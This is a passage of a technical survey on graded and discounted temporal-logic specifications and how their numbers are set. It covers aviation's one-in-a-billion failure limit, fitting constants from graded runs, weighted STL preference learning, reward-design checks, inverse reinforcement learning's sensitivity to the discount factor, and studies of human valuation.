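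One algorithm looks for a policy that satisfies an LTL formula and achieves a discounted reward that reaches the threshold, whatever the environment does. An earlier exact method worked only when the discount factor γ was 1 divided by a whole number, such as ½ or ⅓. In one example, a robot must fetch groceries without colliding with a person and should also keep its distance. With such steep discounting, the robot takes the immediate reward and ends up trapped by the person.

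To allow γ above ½, Bansal and colleagues round the reward down as they add it up. Any policy the algorithm accepts is then certain to reach the threshold, but the algorithm may reject a policy that exceeds it by only a small margin. The designer sets that margin, and a smaller one requires a larger automaton. The automaton also grows as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.67 to 0.89 multiplies the bound on its size by 16.

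### The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft

Most thresholds in this literature are illustrative or, in recent robotics work, quantiles of successful runs. Aviation has a threshold with a documented origin. A failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this number to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s.

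| Step | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents per flight hour | 1 in 1 million | Past accidents |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | About 10% | Rough estimate |
| Limit for all system failures together | 1 in 10 million | The first two numbers |
| Catastrophic failure conditions in an aircraft | 100 | Assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 1 in 1 billion | Equal division |

The first two numbers are purely descriptive, while the third also contains a value judgment that new designs should be no more dangerous than old ones. The fourth is a convenience, because checking the joint limit requires analysing all of an aircraft's systems together, which the British authority found impractical. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and states that the hundred conditions were "assumed, arbitrarily". With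 20 conditions the limit for each condition would have been one in 200 million, and with 500, one in 5 billion.

The limit applies to each condition separately, so the total risk depends on how many there are. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A condition exactly at the limit would then occur 0.06 times on average during the life of the fleet, which fits the official description of such failures as not expected to occur. A hundred such conditions would together cause six accidents on average. The number of conditions also depends on how engineers divide up failures, so a condition that breaks the limit could pass if they described it as two.

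*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine Vertical, reports that EASA plans to extend the number beyond the aircraft for which the authority derived it, to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. The article derives the limit from 100 failure conditions in "a typical large aircraft". By the same reasoning, a small aircraft with fewer such conditions would get a looser limit, unless the regulator also wanted a lower total risk.

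The most serious objection is that nobody can test for such a rate. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If two independent channels each fail with probability 1 in 100,000 during a one-hour flight, both fail with probability 1 in 10 billion, and the design meets the limit. But if one channel failure in a thousand also disables the other channel, the probability is about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA asks for a separate analysis of such common causes, because channels that the calculations treat as independent may not be.

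Software is harder still, since it has no components that wear out at a known rate. The older European text, JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, says that the probability method does not apply directly to software, because nobody can assess how many errors remain after testing. It refers engineers to software development standards instead. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini) argues that no available method can validate failure rates this low for systems that depend on complex software. Some twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the one-in-a-billion requirement had prompted the paper. A controller that an algorithm builds from a temporal formula is also software, so the same difficulty would arise if its specification included such a limit.

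Regulators treat the limit as approximate. According to the FAA, a calculated probability up to three times the limit can count as meeting it. The numbers are not goals or expectations for accident rates. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The binding rules require that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", and the number appears only in the guidance on how to show this.

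The rules also require engineers to assume that any single component can fail, however reliable it is, and to design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. Airbus, Bombardier and others asked the FAA to soften a related requirement on aircraft structures by leaving out single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule published in the same month as the guide, saying that the change would reduce safety.

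The FAA defends keeping the limit unchanged since Concorde because safety in service has been acceptable. That record is good evidence for the combination of the limit, engineering judgment and the rule against single failures, but much weaker evidence for the limit itself, because aircraft designed under the same rules with a limit of one in 300 million might have had much the same record.

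## Whether people can supply the numbers

The British authority could work out its limit for aircraft failures from accident records. No such records exist for most graded specifications, so somebody has to judge what a late grant or a slow delivery is worth. The lottery test would determine these numbers for a user who could answer it, but researchers have mostly asked people for something easier, such as grading a few example runs, choosing between two runs, or judging whether a finished formula is right. Software can also try to infer the numbers from what people do.

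### Grading example runs

Almagor and colleagues assume that designers can grade a few runs more easily than they can pick quality constants. In their method, the designer writes a query, a formula with variables in place of some constants, and supplies example runs, each with a grade or a range of grades. An algorithm then looks for constants that give every run its grade.

In their example, a server acknowledges requests with an "ack". Ideally the ack comes at the next step and lasts for two steps. A one-step ack is also acceptable if it comes within two steps. The designer is sure that a one-step ack deserves at most ¾, but doesn't know how much to take off for a delay, and so writes

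G(req → ((X ack ∧ XX ack) ∨ ∇_¾(∇_x X ack ∨ ∇_y XX ack)))

A one-step ack scores ¾x if it comes at the next step and ¾y if it comes a step later. The designer gives ¾ to a run where every request gets a one-step ack at the next step, so x must be 1. The designer grades a run where the ack always comes a step later "between ⅓ and ½", so y can be anything from 0.44 to 0.67. Almagor and colleagues set y to ½. With a range, the designer doesn't have to choose an exact grade they have no view on, but setting y to ½ is still arbitrary.

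Sometimes no constants fit the grades. Take the simpler request formula G(req → (X grant ∨ ∇_x F grant)). Suppose a designer gives 0.9 to a run with one late grant among many prompt ones, and 0.5 to a run where every grant is late. Both runs have the value x, so no x matches both grades. By grading runs this way, the designer can discover before building anything that the problem is the shape of the formula.

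Their traffic-light example has a less obvious fault of this kind. The lights face north, south, east and west, and at least one should always be green. To set priorities between the directions, the formula replaces "south is green" with ▼_x "south is green", which is 1 if the light is green and x if it is red, and does the same for the other three with their own variables. It then joins the four parts with "or", so the result is 1 if any light is green. The constants matter only when all four lights are red, and then only the largest counts, so no grades could make this formula give one direction priority over another. One of the example grades, 0.4 for a run where all the lights are red at every third step, forces all four constants to be 0.

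Finding the constants is also computationally hard. Almagor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by translating Boolean satisfiability into it, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true. In the translation, each variable has one constant for "true" and one for "false". Runs with grade 0 force at least one constant in each pair to be 0, and a further run with grade 1 forces every clause to contain a constant equal to 1. Any constants that fit the grades therefore give a solution to the satisfiability problem.

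The problem is easy if there is only one graded run and each variable appears once in the formula. Raising a variable then moves the score smoothly in a single direction, so the algorithm can compute the lowest and highest possible scores, and every score in between is achievable. For several runs, Almagor and colleagues solve the problem for each run separately and then combine the answers, for example by averaging them. Exact answers can also be awkward to write down. If ∇_x ∇_x p must equal ½, then x² = ½ and x = 1/√2, or about 0.71. (The paper gives √2, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a quality constant.)

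They tested this fast method on five queries, and also searched exhaustively for the best possible constants:

| Query | Constants to find | Graded runs | Grades met by the best constants | Grades met by the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

Even the best constants met only 19 of the 37 grades. The fourth query has more constants than graded runs, yet the best constants still missed half of its grades. Many of the misses were small, since the fast method came within 0.03 to 0.17 of the grades on average, depending on the query. But fitted constants did not always work well on new runs. When Almagor and colleagues fitted constants to some of the second query's runs and tested them on the rest, the scores were off by 0.47 on average, compared with 0.32 for random constants. They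 warn that this check is unreliable when a designer has picked the runs by hand.

Almagor and colleagues wrote the queries and supplied the grades. No engineers or users took part, so the tests measure how well an algorithm fits grades but not whether people find grading easier than choosing constants. In all five queries, Almagor and colleagues set grades that no constants could meet, even though they had invented the logic. They may have included some of these grades to make the test harder.

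### Choosing between runs

Choosing the better of two runs takes less judgment than grading either one. Rahmani and Fu's method uses such choices to learn a ranking of goals, but other researchers use them to learn numbers. Most of this work relies on weighted signal temporal logic. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced this logic, which adds positive weights to the parts of an "and" or "or", and to the time steps of an "always" or "eventually". For example, if a signal must rise above 0 within five steps, it normally gets the same score whether it does so after one step or five. Higher weights on the early steps give the earlier rise a better score.

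The weights can change a run's score but not whether it passes. Suppose "and" takes the smaller of w₁r₁ and w₂r₂, where w₁ and w₂ are positive weights and r₁ and r₂ are the margins by which the run meets the two parts. If both margins are positive, both products are positive, and so is the smaller one. If either margin is negative, so is its product, and the run fails whatever the weights. The other operators work the same way. A designer can therefore let users choose the weights without a run that breaks the rules ever scoring higher than one that follows them.

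But people can easily misread a weight. In the version above, suppose a run meets both parts by a margin of 1, and the weights are 0.2 for speed and 1 for distance. The score is the smaller product, 0.2, so speed decides it. Among runs that pass, the part with the smaller weight tends to matter more. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this by scaling the weights to add up to 1 and then multiplying each positive margin by one minus its weight, so that a larger weight always means greater importance.

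In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on people's driving preferences. They wrote STL formulas for stopping at a stop sign and for approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scenario, they simulated 100 trajectories that obey the rules, arranged them into 50 pairs and asked eight people which trajectory in each pair they preferred. They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights and, for each person, kept the set that reproduced the most of that person's choices.

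For each person, they learned the weights from 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, and repeated this with ten random splits. The weighted formulas predicted 77.0% of the test choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. The better of two standard learning methods, which use general features of the motion, predicted 76.7% and 88.7%. One test pair changes a person's score on a split by almost 7 percentage points, so with eight people per scenario these differences are too small to show that the formulas predict better.

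The advantage of weighted formulas is in safety. Karagulle and colleagues took one participant's choices at the stop sign and tested each method on pairs where only one trajectory obeyed the rules. The two standard methods, trained only on safe trajectories, ranked the safe one higher in 40% and 31% of cases. The weighted formula always did, as the argument about signs guarantees. When the training data also included 50 pairs with an unsafe trajectory, the standard methods reached 87% and 100%.

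People also contradict themselves. Karagulle and colleagues asked their 50 stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods predicted less well for people who gave less consistent answers. The two raters in the BIRD study also agreed only moderately about naturalness. Asking more questions would help average out such noise, but Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs "could be overwhelming". The formulas have a separate weight for each time step, so many different sets of weights probably fit 50 choices equally well. The stop-sign study also tested only predictions, and nobody rode in a car, even a simulated one, that used the weights learned from their choices.

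Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, learned weights from five comparisons between robot paths and then computed the path that scored highest. Reversing the answer to one comparison produced a visibly different path. They present this as a sign that the method responds to preferences, but a mistaken answer could have the same effect.

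The same paper applies the method to Formula 1. The data are race results instead of human choices, so the weights describe what wins races rather than what people prefer. The formula has five parts: starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. Karagulle and colleagues learned its weights from the Monza races of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and used them to rank the cars in the 2025 race. This ranking put 81.7% of pairs of cars in the correct order when the data included only cars that finished, and 85.3% when it included all cars.

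The weights were less stable than these scores. With only the finishers, starting position was the most important and laps completed the least. With all the cars, lap times came first and laps completed second. Removing lap times from the formula raised the accuracy for all cars on the old races from 85.3% to 90.2%, but lowered it on the new race to 64.7%. Choosing a formula only by its fit to past data would therefore have selected the one that did worse on the new race.

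### Reading a formula back

A designer could also pick the numbers, write the formula and ask the stakeholder to check it. This works only if the stakeholder can tell what the formula allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers whose authors claimed that temporal logic is easy to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone else.

In one test, 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each situation came with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet the specification. They were paid for correct answers.

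On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have got about 50%. Participants were biased toward answering "valid". They were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

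Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, which Siu and colleagues describe as simple compared with the rules a real mobile robot would need.

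These formulas were true or false, so the study did not test whether people understand quality constants or discounts. Somebody who overlooks a losing plan seems unlikely to notice the difference between weights of ¾ and ⅔, which may show up only in rare runs.

People do better when they judge one run at a time. Siu and colleagues found higher accuracy when they reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers with some training in LTL judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. These participants also had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. The two tasks are not strictly comparable, since Greenman's participants chose between two answers instead of three and already knew the logic. But the result gives some support to the approach of Almagor and colleagues, because a designer who grades examples also judges single runs.

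A good interface can also help. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for finding moments in an agent's behaviour by building queries in a version of LTL for finite runs. Participants without training in logic could write queries and interpret the results, and they improved with practice. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints on what the agent does in between. Finding an example of some behaviour is also easier than ruling out every bad plan, which Siu and colleagues asked their participants to do.

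### Choosing rewards for another person

An engineer often sets the numbers on behalf of a stakeholder. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as a check on the engineer's choice. It compares the stakeholder's ranking of some runs, or of lotteries between runs, with the ranking implied by the reward function and discount factor. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

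Suppose the total rewards are 10 for a car that drives safely, 0 for one that stays parked and −50 for one that crashes. A 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rank it below staying parked. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The stakeholder only has to give an ordering, which can also test the distances between the rewards because it can include gambles.

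In the paper's user study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. They were shown a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs. Without the coefficient, they chose the reward function that led to better-trained agents 65% of the time, and about half of them did no better than chance. They chose it 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart of the two rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient.

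However, the researchers had no real expert and generated the ranking from the score they later used to evaluate the agents, so the ranking contained no mistakes and matched the true goal by construction. The study shows that engineers can use a reliable ranking, but not whether stakeholders can produce one. Its measurements of the time saved also leave out the time needed to make the ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic task and human judgments. One of them acted as the expert and chose the better run in each of 148 pairs from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Eleven other practitioners then saw 15 of these pairs and tuned the eight weights of the reward function. All 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each run, and six also saw the coefficient.

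Agents trained on the final weights touched down on the pad in 63% of landings for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the five people without it (p = 0.042). The standard error for the group without it was also 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four's almost never did. If one more person's weights had worked as well, that group's average would have doubled, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

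Participants still changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remains laborious, and then trained reward functions directly on the expert's choices. Those 148 choices reflected one person's views about a game, and nobody checked whether that person would make them again.

### Inferring the numbers from behaviour

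If people can't state the numbers reliably, an observer might infer them from their actions. But a single action usually depends on several numbers. Suppose a user waits ten steps for a guaranteed read-only lock when they could have had a 60% chance of an immediate read-write lock. If a read-write lock is worth 1, a read-only lock is worth λ, and the discount factor is γ, the choice implies that λγ^10 is at least 0.6. With γ = 0.99, λ must be at least 0.66. With γ = 0.96, it must be at least 0.90, and with γ = 0.95 it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. An observer who gets the discount slightly wrong will therefore get the quality constant wrong.

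Inverse reinforcement learning is the general method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It needs a model of how people act on their rewards, for example that they always choose the best action, or that they choose better actions more often. These models include a discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a badly wrong reward function.

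For example, a person in a corridor can enter room A or room B, and has to stay there forever. They enter A. One reward function that explains this choice gives 1 for each step spent in A after entering, and nothing for B. A second is the same, except that it gives 198 for entering B and takes away 2 for each later step there. With γ = 0.99, the discounted later losses add up to 198, so under both functions B is worth 0 and A is worth 99. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 cannot tell the two functions apart.

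Now suppose the person's true discount factor is 0.98. The later losses add up to only 98, so the second function makes B worth 100 and A worth 49. An agent that acts on this function with the true discount factor would enter B. A smaller error can have the same effect if the rewards are larger. If the true discount factor is 0.989, a reward of 990 for entering B and a loss of 10 per step make B worth 90.9 and A worth 89.9.

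The second function comes from the first by a standard change called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to every state, here 200 to room B and 0 elsewhere, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. If the agent's discount factor is also γ, the additions cancel out over time and the ranking of policies does not change. Otherwise they leave a remainder, and since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can be too.

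Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They prove that the inferred function can differ from the true one by 0.5 or almost 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the correct one. They consider 0.5 a very large error, because the two functions are then almost unrelated. The theorem applies to all three standard models of behaviour, in any environment where actions make a difference. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had presumed that nearly correct discount factors would lead to similar policies.

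This is a worst-case result. Nothing in the person's behaviour rules out the strange reward for entering B, but an algorithm biased towards simple reward functions would choose the first one. Skalse and Abate give only preliminary results on how much such assumptions help. They also note that the standard models all assume exponential discounting, which describes many people poorly. In a shorter paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they similarly conclude that, for models of behaviour in general, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

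### Unstable valuations

The designer also cannot look up the correct human discount rate. In their 2002 review, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue collected estimates from several decades of studies, and the annual rates ranged from slightly below zero to infinity. In one 1981 study by Richard Thaler, they ranged from 7% to 345% depending on the sum and the delay. At 7%, $100 in a year is worth about $93 today, and at 345% about $22. Frederick and his co-authors argue that many of the studies also measured other things, such as doubt about whether the money would arrive.

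These rates would be of little use for most temporal specifications anyway. Even 345% a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999997 per minute, so a 40-minute delay lowers the value of something by about 0.01%. A hospital wants its medicine sooner because of what happens to the patient during the delay. A doctor can estimate that effect, but studies of how people trade money over time would not reveal it.

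A user's first answer may also depend on irrelevant details. In an experiment reported in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the highest price they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost everybody offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the first valuation is partly random but later ones are consistent with it.

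A designer who asks for quality constants may face the same problem. If the form on the screen starts with λ = ½, the answers may stay close to ½, and consistency checks would not detect it. The comparisons between products varied less than the prices. The average offer for the trackball was about $9 in the bottom fifth and $26 in the top fifth, but in both groups the average offer for the keyboard was roughly twice as high. This is a reason to ask people to compare outcomes rather than put a value on each one. The problem may also matter less to a designer who judges by the worst case, who only needs to know the order of the outcomes.

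### When rough weights are good enough

The best reply to these difficulties is that the exact numbers often don't matter much. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued this in 1979 for predictions that add up weighted features. In one of his examples, human judges predicted graduate students' grades from features such as test scores, and their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33. A sum with weights fitted statistically to other students reached 0.57, and a sum with equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes concluded that choosing the right features, and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, matters more than the weights.

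The Formula 1 results fit this. For the cars that finished, Karagulle and colleagues compared their optimised weights with the best of 10,000 random sets. The optimised weights did better on the races used for learning, at 92.9% against an average of 86.7%. On the new race the random sets did just as well, at 82.5% against 81.7% for the optimised weights. Leaving out lap times hurt the results far more when the data included all cars.

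How far the argument applies to graded specifications depends on how the features are related. Suppose two features are on the same scale and have correct weights of 3 and 1, but the designer weights them equally. The table shows how closely the designer's totals follow the correct ones.

| Correlation between the two features | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
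| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

Good students tend to do well on several measures at once, so the first rows describe Dawes's case. The last rows come closer to describing an optimising agent, because it chooses among Pareto optimal policies, where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another.

Even then, the damage from a wrong weight depends on the options. A rough weight was enough for the hospital robot with three routes, because very different weights all led to the loop. Suppose instead that the robot can reach any pair of scores a and b with a² + b² = 1. With weights of 3 and 1, the best choice is a = 0.95 and b = 0.32. With equal weights, it is 0.71 for both. A designer who wrongly uses equal weights loses about 11% of the achievable value, which may be tolerable, but the robot behaves quite differently.

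Dawes's argument also concerns sums, and graded formulas often combine their parts in other ways. When "and" takes the smaller of two weighted scores, doubling one weight by mistake can prevent that part from ever affecting the result. Errors in discount factors are worse because they compound with every step. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.98 leaves little more than a third of the value that 0.99 does. A designer can therefore guess the weights in an average over a few clearly different options, but should check a guessed discount factor against the longest delay the system will meet.
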